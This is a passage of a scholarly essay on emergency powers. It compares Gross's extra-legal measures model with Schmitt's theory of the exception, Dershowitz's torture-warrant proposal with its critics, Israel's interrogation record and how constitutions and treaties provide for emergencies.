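George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, stresses that Schmitt wanted these powers used to save the republic. In 1932 Schmitt argued that parties hostile to the constitution should not have an equal chance to win power. But on February 28, 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed a decree, prepared by Hitler's cabinet, that suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48. The decree let the police jail the government's opponents indefinitely, and it stayed in force until 1945. Even the strict reading of Article 48 allowed those suspensions, so winning the scholarly dispute with Schmitt over how to read it would not have helped much. The article did require the suspensions to be temporary, but by then nobody could enforce that limit.

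### What Gross takes and what he rejects

Gross takes from Schmitt the claim that rules written in advance cannot cover every crisis. Before proposing his own model, he examined Schmitt's theory at length in *The Normless and Exceptionless Exception* (Gross, 2000). The title sums up his complaint that no rules restrain Schmitt's exception and that it is so broad it stops being exceptional.

Gross rejects the idea that the person who decides on the exception is not subject to judgment. Schmitt's sovereign stands outside the ordinary legal system yet still belongs to it, because he decides whether to suspend it. He does not break the law, because he has suspended it. In Gross's model nobody suspends the law, so an official who acts against it breaks it.

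Schmitt also gives the sovereign a monopoly on the last decision, while Gross gives that decision to the public, so by Schmitt's definition the official in Gross's model is not sovereign. Schmitt did not object in principle to the people being sovereign, but he added that this meant "those who identify themselves directly with the people". Gross's model requires actual voters or legislators to decide, and they may disagree with an official who claims to speak for them.

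Schmitt and Gross also disagree about enemies. Schmitt held that the central distinction in politics is between friend and enemy, and that in a critical situation the state must decide who its domestic enemies are. Gross lists the division between "us" and "them" among the lines that governments draw to reassure people that emergency measures will only affect someone else, and he doubts that this division will last.

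Loevy adds that Gross, unlike Schmitt, does not regard the limits of law as a threat to liberalism. Liberals already had Locke's prerogative, a power based on trust between the people and their ruler. *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* likewise presents Gross's model as a revised version of Locke's idea, but notes that critics find traces of Schmitt in it. Schmitt thought the exception had no place in Locke's theory of the constitutional state.

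### When the official controls the evidence and the police

The difference between Gross and Schmitt is clear in theory, but it could disappear in practice if the official who breaks the law also controls what the public learns and who can safely object.

In the summer of 1934 Hitler had at least 85 people in Germany killed without trial, including leaders of his own storm troopers and a former chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher. His cabinet then issued a one-sentence law declaring the killings legal as self-defense of the state. Hitler took responsibility for them before the Reichstag, which applauded, and Schmitt defended him in a law journal. This was an extreme case of an official using illegal force in what he called an emergency, acknowledging it in public and receiving approval afterward.

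Gross has two answers. First, Hitler never admitted breaking the law; he claimed to have acted as the nation's supreme judge. Second, the approval was worthless because nobody could safely have withheld it. The second answer matters more, because an admission of illegality would have made no difference to the Reichstag of 1934. Public judgment distinguishes Gross's model from Schmitt's theory only where the official can lose. Lincoln held an election during the Civil War, and in August 1864 he expected to lose it. Hindenburg could dissolve a Reichstag that rejected his decrees, although he then had to face the voters.

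Gross's model does not protect the institutions that judge officials afterward. It assumes that elections, juries and an independent legislature will still exist when the emergency ends. That is a fair assumption for a single act of torture by a police chief, who cannot postpone an election or dismiss a judge. It is much less safe for a head of government, particularly one whose emergency measures include arresting politicians or closing newspapers.

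Even in a secure democracy, officials' control of information makes it hard for voters to judge them. An official who foiled a plot can usually say that the most convincing evidence must remain secret. Voters can still punish him, but they have to rely on his own account of the danger to decide whether he was justified. Gross's proposal would need a court or legislative committee that could see the secret evidence, and his critics can fairly ask why that body could not have supervised the official earlier.

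### Black holes and grey holes

Among defenders of legality, Dyzenhaus has been Gross's most persistent critic. He objects that action outside the law creates a legal black hole, a space that the rule of law does not control. In his view, anyone who accepts that such a space is necessary has conceded Schmitt's main point.

Dyzenhaus develops part of this objection against Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor who would give judges only a small role during an emergency and rely mainly on constitutional limits enforced by the legislature. Dyzenhaus asks how the law can keep an emergency within limits if it does almost nothing during one. Courts that had deferred to the executive on each detention would have to enforce the constitution against it. A similar problem arises for Gross, who believes legal restraints fail in a crisis yet expects legal institutions to deal later with the official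 who broke the law.

Gross can reply that time makes the difference, since the Supreme Court took up the issue of military trials only after the Civil War was over. This is a good reply for emergencies that end, but it is weak for a country such as South Africa under apartheid, where a 1963 law let the police hold people for interrogation for up to ninety days and later security laws allowed indefinite detention.

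Dyzenhaus would instead keep every emergency measure under law, with all three branches of government sharing the work. Judges would presume that the legislature intends to respect basic rights and read its statutes accordingly. The executive would have to give reasons that others could check. Where ordinary courts are badly suited to the task, the legislature would create special bodies such as Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal set up to review deportations on security grounds. If a statute plainly rules out any such control, judges should say publicly that the government has left the rule of law. He distinguishes this ideal from mere rule *by* law, which accepts any measure that a statute authorizes.

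His own evidence shows how seldom judges have managed it. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), Britain's highest court considered a wartime regulation that allowed a minister to detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origin or associations. The majority held that the minister's word was enough. South Africa's highest court reasoned similarly when it ruled that it could not order the police to give Albie Sachs, a detained lawyer, reading or writing materials. Dyzenhaus argues that this decision encouraged the security forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity.

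In his *Liversidge* dissent, Lord Atkin insisted that courts should examine the minister's reasons. But the historian Brian Simpson doubts that this would have helped the prisoners much, because the secret services would have controlled what the judges saw. His doubt leads to the main objection to Dyzenhaus's approach, that it will produce legal grey holes. In a grey hole, prisoners have some legal protections, but too few to make a difference, and the government can say that a court has approved what it did.

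Dyzenhaus himself gives a good example. In 2004 the British government proposed to exclude the courts almost entirely from immigration cases. The lord chief justice, Lord Woolf, condemned the plan as contrary to the rule of law, and the government replaced it with a review on paper by one judge. Under the version of this procedure already in force, applicants had five days to apply and no further appeal. Woolf welcomed the change. The judge who had designed the original procedure also heard and rejected the legal challenge to it. Dyzenhaus suspects that the extreme proposal attracted the criticism so that the milder one could pass.

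Dyzenhaus accepts that a grey hole can do more harm than a black one, because the appearance of legality makes it harder to attack. He also thinks that judges who cannot uphold the rule of law should admit it. This brings him surprisingly close to Gross, who prefers an honest breach of the law to a dishonest interpretation of it. In *Schmitt v. Dicey*, Dyzenhaus (2006) even leaves room for indemnity after the event, provided that nobody can count on it in advance. The two still disagree about whether officials should be told beforehand that they may break the law in an extreme case. Dyzenhaus has the better argument, because Jefferson's and Lincoln's conduct suggests that officials who think the nation is in danger do not need the encouragement.

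Grey holes can also help prisoners. After the attacks of 2001, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. The Court of Appeal, with Woolf giving the lead judgment, accepted this. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that the law was discriminatory and incompatible with human rights. It had no power to strike the law down, but the following year Parliament replaced detention with restrictions on suspects outside prison. The detainees won because they could apply to a court, although by then some had spent three years in Belmarsh prison. Under Gross's model they might have had to wait for the emergency to end.

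### Lazar and Agamben on the exception

The political theorist Nomi Lazar thinks Schmitt's framework has misled his opponents as well as his followers. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) she rejects the division of political life into normal times with rules and exceptional times without them. Governments restrict liberty every day for the sake of order and safety. Quarantine laws, for example, allow officials to confine people who have done nothing wrong. In a crisis order and safety count for more, but liberty and other values still matter. Power also remains restrained when formal legal limits weaken, because leaders still depend on colleagues and subordinates and are still morally responsible for what they do.

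The Frankfurt kidnapping supports Lazar, because Daschner's department heads resisted his order to hurt Gäfgen before any court was involved. If Lazar is right, Gross is wrong to describe a choice between bending the law and "going completely outside" it. A police chief who orders torture breaks one law but is still subject to all the others, and to the disapproval of his staff. However, her account makes it harder to say when an emergency power should lapse. If emergencies differ from ordinary life only in degree, a government can always claim that the danger is still a little above normal.

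The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben is more pessimistic. He traces the state of exception from the French Revolution through the two world wars and argues that by the middle of the twentieth century it had become the dominant form of government. His model is the *iustitium*, a Roman measure that brought the law to a standstill and left a void in which officials could do as they liked, and he rejects the comparison with the Roman dictator.

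If this is true, Gross's model cannot work, because it relies on the public judging emergency measures after the danger has passed. The best evidence for Agamben is Germany after February 1933. The evidence on recent democracies is more mixed. Antal (2025), in *Concepts and Dangers of Authoritarian Law and Politics*, reports a survey by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg of 106 countries' responses to Covid-19 up to July 2020. Just over half of the countries relied on legislation. Of those with detailed emergency provisions in their constitutions, only 43% declared a constitutional emergency. Democracies declared one somewhat more often than authoritarian governments did.

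Agamben's defenders can answer that the exception is most complete when it needs no declaration because ordinary statutes already allow it. That may be true in some countries, but if declaring an emergency and not declaring one both confirm the theory, these figures cannot test it. Agamben's claim is better read as a warning about a tendency than as a description of how most governments work.

### Whether the charge holds

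Recent work on emergency law still groups Gross with Schmitt, mainly because both argue that unforeseeable dangers may require means that nobody can specify in advance. This is too weak a basis for the charge, because people who share that premise can reach very different conclusions. More than a century before Schmitt, Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist* that the circumstances endangering nations are infinite, and he used the point to argue for a strong government under a constitution.

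The charge that Gross repeats Schmitt is fair with regard to prisoners, because neither theory protects them while the emergency lasts. It is wrong about officials, who can be convicted in Gross's model but not in Schmitt's theory, though this difference depends on how secure the courts and elections are.

The charge also exaggerates how useful the model would be to a would-be autocrat. Antal draws on the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who finds that modern autocrats usually win elections and then change the law in their favor by legal means. Hitler's government, too, claimed that its murders were legal. Rulers who can obtain a statute or a compliant court have no reason to publicly admit to a crime.

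## Dershowitz's torture warrants

Under Gross's model, an official who tortures a prisoner to stop a catastrophe commits a crime and admits it. Alan Dershowitz, who taught law at Harvard, would have the official go to a judge first. If the judge issued a warrant, the torture would be lawful and the official would have no crime to admit. In Gross's terms this is accommodation, because the law is adjusted to permit the measure. Gross's 2004 article, *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, responds to Dershowitz's proposal.

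### The origin of the proposal

Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, traces the idea to a visit to Israel in the late 1980s, when he taught a Hebrew University class on civil liberties in times of crisis. He learned that the General Security Service, also called the Shin Bet, was using what it called "moderate physical pressure" on terrorism suspects. Interrogators typically put a suspect in a dark room with a smelly sack over his head, played loud noise, seated him in a very uncomfortable position and shook him hard.

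When Dershowitz condemned these methods in his lectures, Israelis across the political spectrum asked about the ticking bomb. He concluded that an extremely rare case was being used to justify a routine practice, so he asked his audiences why they didn't limit the methods to ticking-bomb cases and require a judge's approval in advance. The government rejected the suggestion, and Israeli judges were horrified at the thought of having to approve torture.

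Dershowitz brought the proposal to the United States in a newspaper article of November 8, 2001. Federal officials were then reportedly exploring how much coercion they could use in interrogations, according to Parry's *Torture warrants and the rule of law*. Dershowitz developed the proposal the next year in his book *Why Terrorism Works*. He says that he opposes torture and wants less of it, and he asks whether a democracy that is going to torture anyway should do so with or without a warrant.

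### What the warrant would require

Under Dershowitz's proposal, interrogators would apply for a warrant when they believed that only torture could prevent an imminent attack. *Warrant to Torture?* (Allen, 2005) sets out the terms in his book. The interrogators would present their evidence against the prisoner, and the court would keep a record of every application and warrant. The prisoner would have a chance to talk. If he refused, he would receive immunity from prosecution based on what he revealed under torture. The methods would have to be "nonlethal" and cause no permanent physical injury. Dershowitz's best-known example is a sterilized needle under the fingernail.

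Dershowitz prefers that a judge sign the warrant because judges are supposed to weigh security against liberty, but he accepts that approval by a senior member of the executive would also create accountability. In *Warming Up to Torture*, Dershowitz (2006) changed the signer to "the president or a federal judge". He added that a preliminary warrant could take minutes, with a more thorough review afterward. Interrogators who followed the warrant's terms would presumably face no charges, since Dershowitz objects to making them risk prison by guessing how a court will later judge the case.

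Dershowitz is much less clear about how strong the evidence must be. Allen finds that the book moves between "compelling evidence" and "probable cause", the ordinary standard for a search warrant. American courts do not require a better-than-even chance for probable cause. Dershowitz also leaves unclear whether interrogators could torture only convicted terrorists or suspects as well. In a real emergency, the prisoner would almost always be a suspect, because there would have been no time for a trial. Under the looser standard, a judge could properly authorize the torture of someone who probably knew nothing.

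The argument for the warrant has three premises:

1. In a true ticking-bomb case, officials will torture whatever the law says.
2. Open and accountable torture is better than hidden torture.
3. Requiring a warrant would reduce the total amount of torture.

Someone who accepts all three could still reject the warrant because they believe a state should never approve torture, even to reduce it. Dershowitz treats the legitimacy that a warrant would give to torture as the main drawback of his proposal.

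### Whether officials will torture anyway

Dershowitz regularly asks his audiences whether officials would use nonlethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, and he reports that almost nobody says no. His best real example is *Leon v. Wainwright*, a 1984 appeals court decision. Florida police arrested a kidnapper as he collected the ransom for a taxi driver, then twisted his arm and choked him until he told them where the driver was. Prosecutors charged none of the officers, and the judges said the officers had acted reasonably to protect someone from injury or death.

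Some cases count against Dershowitz's argument. In Frankfurt, Daschner's department heads resisted his order to hurt a kidnapper. Allen recounts that Paul Teitgen, a senior French official in Algiers during the Algerian War, refused to authorize the torture of a man caught planting a bomb near the gasworks. People feared that a second bomb would endanger the whole city, but none exploded. Some officials will therefore obey a ban even under great pressure, and a warrant might persuade them to torture.

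In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz* (2004), Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote a well-known book on pain and torture, accepts Dershowitz's prediction that many people would torture to save a city. But she thinks that many would also go to prison to save it, and that more people have given their lives for others than have been willing to torture. If so, a rescuer doesn't need immunity in advance. In her view, Dershowitz assumes that an interrogator brave enough to overcome his aversion to torture would be too cowardly to accept the punishment.

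Other critics say that the ticking-bomb case hardly ever occurs. In *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, Kim Lane Scheppele says that people who argue from it imagine a lone individual making a moral choice, although in reality a professional interrogator would be following an institution's rules. They also assume that the bomb exists, that the prisoner knows where it is, and that what he says under torture will be true. Scheppele thought that the campaign against terrorism had never produced such a case and most likely never would.

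Scarry uses the American detentions after September 11 to illustrate the problem of identifying the right prisoner. In two and a half years the government held five thousand foreign nationals as suspected terrorists without access to lawyers. It charged three with terrorism-related acts, and two of those were acquitted. These figures show how unreliable a government's suspicion can be just after an attack, but they are not a fair estimate of how often an interrogator would be wrong about a bomb, since officials did not claim that each detainee knew of one.

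Dershowitz can accept much of this, because he too thinks that true ticking-bomb cases are extremely rare. He wants the warrant to confine torture to those cases, which assumes that a judge can recognize one quickly. He also predicts that the public would favor torture if it could stop an imminent act of mass terrorism. Scheppele cites a January 2005 poll of 1,008 American adults, 59% of whom said they would not approve of torturing known terrorists, even those who knew details of future attacks. The question did not mention an imminent attack, so the poll doesn't refute his prediction, but it suggests that shows of hands from his audiences are a poor guide to what the public would accept.

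### Whether open torture is better than hidden torture

Dershowitz is most persuasive about the dangers of secrecy. He blames the abuses at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, on leaders who denied using torture while hinting that interrogators should do whatever was necessary. If the rules had required written approval, soldiers could not have claimed that their superiors had quietly authorized the abuses, and superiors could not have denied knowing about them. He also cites General Paul Aussaresses, who decades after the Algerian War published an account of supervising torture there. French prosecutors charged him only for trying to justify the torture.

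Scarry replies that Dershowitz gives the existing ban on torture too little credit. Newspapers, legislators and human rights groups such as Amnesty International already document torture while demanding that it stop, and Abu Ghraib came to light without a warrant system. She also doubts that warrants would bring much accountability. A warrant would create a record but also protect the interrogator who had it, and interrogators who tortured without one would leave no more of a record than they do now. She cites the legal historian Akhil Amar, who found that search warrants often shielded officers from trespass suits.

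A warrant could also make torture respectable. Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued that officials would test the limits of any rule permitting torture, and that it is better to keep the prohibition but not enforce it in extreme circumstances. Dershowitz answers that this amounts to tolerating lawlessness whenever someone calls the circumstances extreme.

Dershowitz (2004), in *The Torture Warrant*, also responds to Justice Jackson's "loaded weapon" warning about precedents. He argues that *Korematsu* became notorious because the Supreme Court had openly approved the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans, and that declining to review the order would have set a more dangerous precedent, that no court may examine emergency decisions.

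That may be right about *Korematsu*'s reputation, but the Court did not expressly repudiate the decision until 2018, and public shame came far too late for the people the army had removed. A torture warrant statute would also be a standing rule that interrogators could use every week, unlike a single discredited judgment.

Others object on principle. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends civil rights in court, rejects torture warrants because it opposes all torture, with or without a judge's approval. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls the prohibition a "legal archetype", a rule that stands for something larger than itself. On this view, an exception would weaken other rules too. Allen adds that torture consists of domination and humiliation as well as pain, so limiting physical injury leaves much of the wrong in place. Many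 survivors describe the humiliation and helplessness as worse and longer lasting than the pain, but Dershowitz writes as if "nonlethal" torture were clearly a lesser harm than killing.

### Whether warrants would reduce torture

Dershowitz says he cannot see how a warrant requirement could increase torture, since it "simply imposes an additional level of prior review". His main example is wiretapping. In the early 1960s the attorney general could approve a national security wiretap without a judge, and the Kennedy administration tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Dershowitz thinks no judge today would approve such a tap and no agent would ask for one.

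The comparison overlooks that torture is a crime, whereas officials at the time claimed the power to order such wiretaps on their own. Requiring a warrant for the wiretaps therefore added a check to a practice that already had official approval. A torture warrant would also add a check, but it would remove the threat of prison.

Whether warrants reduce the total amount of torture depends on whether they prevent more cases than they add. Suppose, for illustration only, that interrogators now torture 100 prisoners a year in secret. Once warrants are available, judges' refusals and the trouble of applying prevent 40 of these cases. The other 60 continue, with or without a warrant. But officers who used to obey the ban can now apply too. The total falls to 80 if judges approve 20 of their requests, and rises to 120 if they approve 60.

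Dershowitz would say that nobody enforces the ban on torture, so warrants would not remove any real threat of prison. But if prosecutors ignore torture now, they would presumably also ignore torture without a warrant, and an interrogator would have no reason to apply for one. If prosecutors are willing to punish him for bypassing the judge, they could enforce the existing ban. Similarly, an official who will torture whatever the law says will probably do so whatever the judge says. Dershowitz adds that the warrant requirement must be "properly enforced", but much of the reduction in torture would then come from the enforcement.

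Dershowitz could reasonably reply that warrants would make enforcement easier. A jury that sympathizes with an interrogator who had no lawful option may be harder on one who could have called a judge and chose not to. A judge's refusal based on the evidence might also persuade an officer who would ignore a general prohibition. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

Allen objects that the argument for torture depends on there being no time for anything else, while the argument for warrants depends on careful scrutiny. Gathering evidence takes time, and a judge needs more time to test it. A government that wants speed will have to accept thinner evidence and less qualified judges. The ACLU made a related point years later, when Dershowitz asked why it wanted courts to review the government's targeted killings but rejected torture warrants. It answered that killing, unlike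 torture, is sometimes lawful, and that it had not asked for "killing warrants" either. Outside war zones, it said, the government may kill only to stop an imminent threat, when there is no time for a court to weigh the evidence.

A preliminary warrant issued in minutes would solve the problem of speed. But the interrogators would torture the prisoner based on that quick decision, before the thorough review took place.

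Allen also cites Seth Kreimer, a law professor, who expects security officers to apply for torture warrants far too often, because applying would pass the responsibility to a judge, and an officer who missed a bomb after not applying would be blamed. Parry also opposes the warrant, but he thinks its extra layers of review might well reduce abuse. Investigators would have to convince government lawyers, the lawyers might have to convince their superiors, and a judge might examine a request for torture more closely than a request for a search.

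The historical evidence on whether warrants limit torture is weak. Dershowitz cites sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, where the Privy Council, the monarch's closest advisers, authorized torture mostly to uncover plots. Allen replies that the practice ended in the early seventeenth century and never became part of the ordinary bureaucracy. In France, where torture did become part of the bureaucracy, it lasted much longer. He writes that once a legal system admits torture at all, the class of people whom officials may torture generally grows. Dershowitz has said that he would reconsider his proposal if warrants turned out to increase torture.

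### The surveillance court

The closest modern parallel is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to hear requests to spy on suspected foreign agents and terrorists in the United States. The judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Scarry wrote in 2004 that the court had refused one of about 25,000 requests in twenty-five years. The Justice Department's annual reports to Congress give somewhat different totals but a similar rate, with about a dozen refusals in roughly 34,000 requests from 1979 through 2012.

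Dershowitz fairly replies to Scarry that the number of refusals leaves out requests that officials never make. He gives the example of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student arrested in August 2001 and later convicted over the September 11 plot. The government did not ask to search his computer because its lawyers thought a judge would refuse. The case supports the claim that requiring warrants deters requests, though this search might have been useful.

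Judges also change requests without refusing them. In 2013 the court's presiding judge told senators that about a quarter of the requests in a three-month period had changed substantively after the court raised questions. Later official statistics, which count such changes, show that in 2017 the court rejected 26 of 1,614 requests outright (1.6%), rejected 50 in part and modified 391. Calling the court a rubber stamp is therefore unfair, though it rarely refuses a request outright.

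Even an attentive judge can approve a bad request when nobody argues for the target. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found seventeen significant errors and omissions in the applications. Several layers of government lawyers had reviewed them, and Parry sees some promise in that kind of process.

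Officials may also bypass a court that already exists. After September 11, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court's approval. The public learned of this in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

Surveillance warrants are an imperfect guide to how torture warrants would work. A judge would probably hesitate more over torture than over a wiretap, and would receive far fewer requests. But a wiretap runs for weeks or months, so a judge can demand reports and refuse to renew it, while most of the harm of torture takes place under the first order. Surveillance judges also decide mainly whether the target is probably a foreign agent, which is easier than deciding whether a bomb exists, whether the prisoner knows where it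 is and whether anything else would make him talk. The surveillance court's record is therefore better evidence of the weakness of secret, one-sided hearings than of how often judges would approve torture.

### Judgment before or after the act

Gross and Dershowitz both expect torture to occur in a catastrophe and want it to be visible. Gross writes that advocates of warrants and of later ratification share a desire for openness, accountability and candor. He and Dershowitz disagree mainly about whether someone should judge the act before or after it happens.

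Gross calls his position "pragmatic absolutism". He defends the absolute ban both because torture is wrong in itself and because exceptions to it have bad practical effects. In his article's conclusion, much of which Froomkin (2004) quotes in *Oren Gross on Torture*, Gross agrees that officials who break the ban in a catastrophe bear a heavy burden. He cites the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who said that only perfectly extraordinary circumstances would lead anyone to take the risk, and that "that's the point".

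Dershowitz thinks this burden falls in the wrong place. He predicts that no jury would convict an interrogator who turned out to be right, even if his reasons were weak or bigoted, while some juries would convict one who had excellent reasons but turned out to be wrong. A judge who rules beforehand can rely only on the evidence available at the time. Dershowitz compares the choice to torture with the decision on September 11 about whether to shoot down hijacked airliners, which he says nobody would have wanted to leave to an individual pilot and, later, a jury.

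The objection to judging interrogators by luck is sound, but Jefferson's rule answers it, because a later court can ask what the interrogator reasonably believed. The airliner example shows that someone senior should decide, but Gross's model allows this too, since a minister or president can break the law openly. A judge who rules beforehand hears only the interrogators' account, whereas a later court can also hear the prisoner.

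Scarry adds that the risk of punishment makes an interrogator examine his own certainty. If he is sure enough to torture someone, he should be sure enough to risk his own freedom, and if he hesitates to take that risk, he should doubt his evidence. She writes that a warrant removes this test unless the judge who signs it also agrees to go to jail.

Gross comes close to admitting a weakness in his position. He concedes that he may be trying to have his cake and eat it, by supporting an absolute ban on the ground that it won't be absolute in practice. He also writes that most people believe officials would torture in a real catastrophe, and that he thinks most people hope they would. Froomkin, a law professor, says this last line worries him. Such a hope does weaken the uncertainty that Gross relies on to deter officials.

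Other scholars also favor judgment after the act but describe its legal effect differently. Allhoff, in *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, prefers the necessity defense, which would legally justify torture in an extreme case. Ambos holds that the ban on torture must be absolute in advance, but that an investigator may escape criminal responsibility because his duties conflicted. In 2006, former President Bill Clinton suggested a compromise in which the president would take responsibility for a specific case and could submit it to the surveillance court afterward. Parry, who also prefers later judgment, concedes that it works only if prosecutors charge people who torture.

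### Israel before and after 1999

Israel has tried versions of both approaches. In 1987 the government appointed a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, after it emerged that Shin Bet interrogators had routinely lied in court about their methods. The commission considered letting Shin Bet operate in a "twilight zone" outside the law, having the state claim to follow the law while ignoring violations, and regulating interrogations by law. It chose regulation, and its report approved a moderate measure of physical pressure on the basis of the necessity defense. A secret section gave detailed guidelines.

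This was prior authorization, but by general rules and without a judge deciding each case. Dershowitz criticized it because the necessity defense is meant for someone facing a sudden emergency, not for an agency with a long-term policy. Israel's version of the defense even covered harm to a person's "honour or property". He also noted that the commission refused to let the same defense excuse interrogators who had committed perjury, although they had considered lying just as necessary.

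The use of pressure, at first exceptional, became common. In 1998 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the service was torturing at least 850 people a year. The United Nations Committee against Torture had concluded in 1997 that the methods amounted to torture. Israel's delegation denied this and said the methods had helped prevent about 90 attacks in two years, which outsiders could not check.

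On September 6, 1999, the Supreme Court ruled against the service. The Court's president, Aharon Barak, noted that terrorist attacks had killed 121 people and injured 707 in less than two and a half years, but he held that interrogators had no legal power to shake suspects, force them into painful positions or deprive them of sleep in order to break them. Necessity could not authorize such methods in advance, but an interrogator who faced charges could raise it as a defense. For that defense, the danger could count as imminent even if a bomb would not explode for weeks, provided it was certain to explode. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, remained free to consider legislation.

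Dershowitz admired the ruling but thought it unfair to leave interrogators unsure of their legal position. Barak's reading of imminence supports the case for warrants, because a judge has time to consider one carefully if the bomb is weeks away. Dershowitz also argues that the Court could confront the methods only because the Landau Commission had openly acknowledged them. This is the best evidence for his premise about openness, but it is weaker evidence for his premise about reducing torture, because twelve years of official approval followed the acknowledgment.

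The ruling seems to have reduced the practice at first. In 2002 a senior Shin Bet official told the newspaper *Haaretz* that interrogators had used exceptional pressure on 90 Palestinians since the judgment, on the ground that they were ticking bombs. That number is far lower than the earlier estimate, though the two are not strictly comparable because the number comes from the service and the estimate from its critics.

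However, interrogators were rarely judged afterward. Within two months of the ruling, the attorney general issued guidelines describing when he might decline to prosecute, and senior Shin Bet officials kept approving exceptional methods internally. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, counted more than 1,200 complaints from 2001 to the early 2020s. Very few led to a criminal investigation, and none led to an indictment. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to order an investigation into the interrogation of Fares Tbeish, a Hamas member questioned about hidden weapons, and accepted that the necessity defense could apply. The following year Samer Arbeed, a suspect in a bombing that had killed a teenage girl, was hospitalized with broken ribs and kidney failure after an interrogation. The authorities closed the case over his interrogation in 2021 without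 charges. Since October 2023 human rights groups have reported abuse on a much larger scale, much of it in military detention camps.

Israel did not fully test either design. No judge issued warrants for particular prisoners before 1999, and after 1999 no interrogator publicly admitted breaking the law and asked for forgiveness. Israel's experience does count against general authorization, under which treatment meant for exceptional cases became routine. It also supports Parry's concession, because interrogators who saw over a thousand complaints end without an indictment had little to fear from a court. The public, which Gross expects to judge officials, could not judge the interrogators either, because Israeli law makes it a crime to publish the names of Shin Bet employees.

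## How constitutions provide for emergencies

Most emergency laws permit a whole class of measures for a time, such as detention without trial or the seizure of private property, and leave officials to choose the particular acts, whereas a torture warrant would permit one act against one prisoner. Officials who stay within an emergency law have no lawbreaking to answer for afterward, so the law itself has to restrain them. Its drafters decide who may declare an emergency, how grave the danger must be, what powers follow, which rights nobody may suspend, who can end the emergency and when it lapses. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, finds that constitutions devote far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end, and calls this the "exit problem".

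### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the consuls, the two chief magistrates elected each year, appoint a dictator. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, describes the limits on the office. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist giving up power unless the danger was real. The dictator served a nonrenewable term of at most six months. He commanded the army and the police and had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money, could not judge civil cases and could not start a foreign war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and by Ackerman's account none of them stayed past his term.

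The Romans controlled who chose a dictator and how long he served, but did not define an emergency or list the measures he could take. This worked while politicians feared the consequences of breaking the rules. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the title without the six-month limit, and each had an army loyal to him. Ackerman admires the Roman design but thinks it impractical today, because modern countries choose experienced politicians to lead them and would be unlikely to replace a leader like Churchill just as a war began.

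### Rights that no emergency can suspend

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United Nations adopted in 1966, lets a government set aside many of its obligations under the treaty in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", if it officially proclaims the emergency. The government's measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. They may not conflict with its other duties under international law or discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

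Some rights remain in force in any emergency. A government may never arbitrarily take life, torture or enslave people, jail them for failing to fulfill a contract, punish them under a retroactive criminal law, deny that they are persons before the law, or suppress freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Dershowitz's torture warrants would therefore violate the treaty even in a true ticking-bomb case.

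This list omits the right not to be detained arbitrarily, although detention is the power governments most often want against suspected terrorists. In 2001 the committee that monitors the treaty said that a prisoner must still be able to ask a court whether his detention is lawful. The ban on discrimination is also limited. Ackerman notes that when the United States joined the treaty, it recorded its understanding that emergency measures may affect one group more than others.

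A government that uses Article 4 must immediately tell the other member countries which obligations it has set aside and why, and must tell them again when it restores those obligations. It does not need their consent, and the article sets no time limit.

### The American patchwork

The US Constitution has very few provisions for emergencies. The main one is the Suspension Clause, which restricts the suspension of habeas corpus. At the convention of 1787, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed allowing suspension only on "the most urgent occasions" and for no more than twelve months. The convention adopted Gouverneur Morris's wording, which allowed suspension only in cases of rebellion or invasion but set no time limit. The surviving notes do not explain why. New York later asked for a six-month limit and did not get it. In 1871, when Congress allowed President Grant to suspend the writ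 against the Ku Klux Klan, it set its own time limit, the end of its next regular session.

Most other emergency powers come from statutes. In the 1970s a Senate committee counted at least 470 that gave the president additional powers in a national emergency. Together, the committee said, they gave him enough authority to rule the country "without reference to normal constitutional processes". Old declarations also stayed in force for decades. Truman's 1950 declaration, issued for the Korean War, later served as a legal basis for the embargo against Cuba.

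Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on old declarations and set a procedure for new ones. The president declares an emergency by proclamation, names the statutes he intends to use, and reports to Congress on his orders and spending. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it by publishing a notice. Every six months, each house "shall meet" to consider ending the emergency. The act does not define an emergency, and the House rejected a proposed definition. The House also rejected an amendment that would have ended any emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to extend it.

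Congress could originally end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that the president cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, and two years later Congress substituted a joint resolution, which he can veto. Ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes two thirds of both houses, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can prevent it. Even if Congress ended the emergency, the president could declare a new one. According to Ackerman, as of 2004 neither house had ever met for the six-month review, and courts would not force them to. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border. Both houses voted to end it, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him (Weitzman 2021).

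### Youngstown and Justice Jackson's three categories

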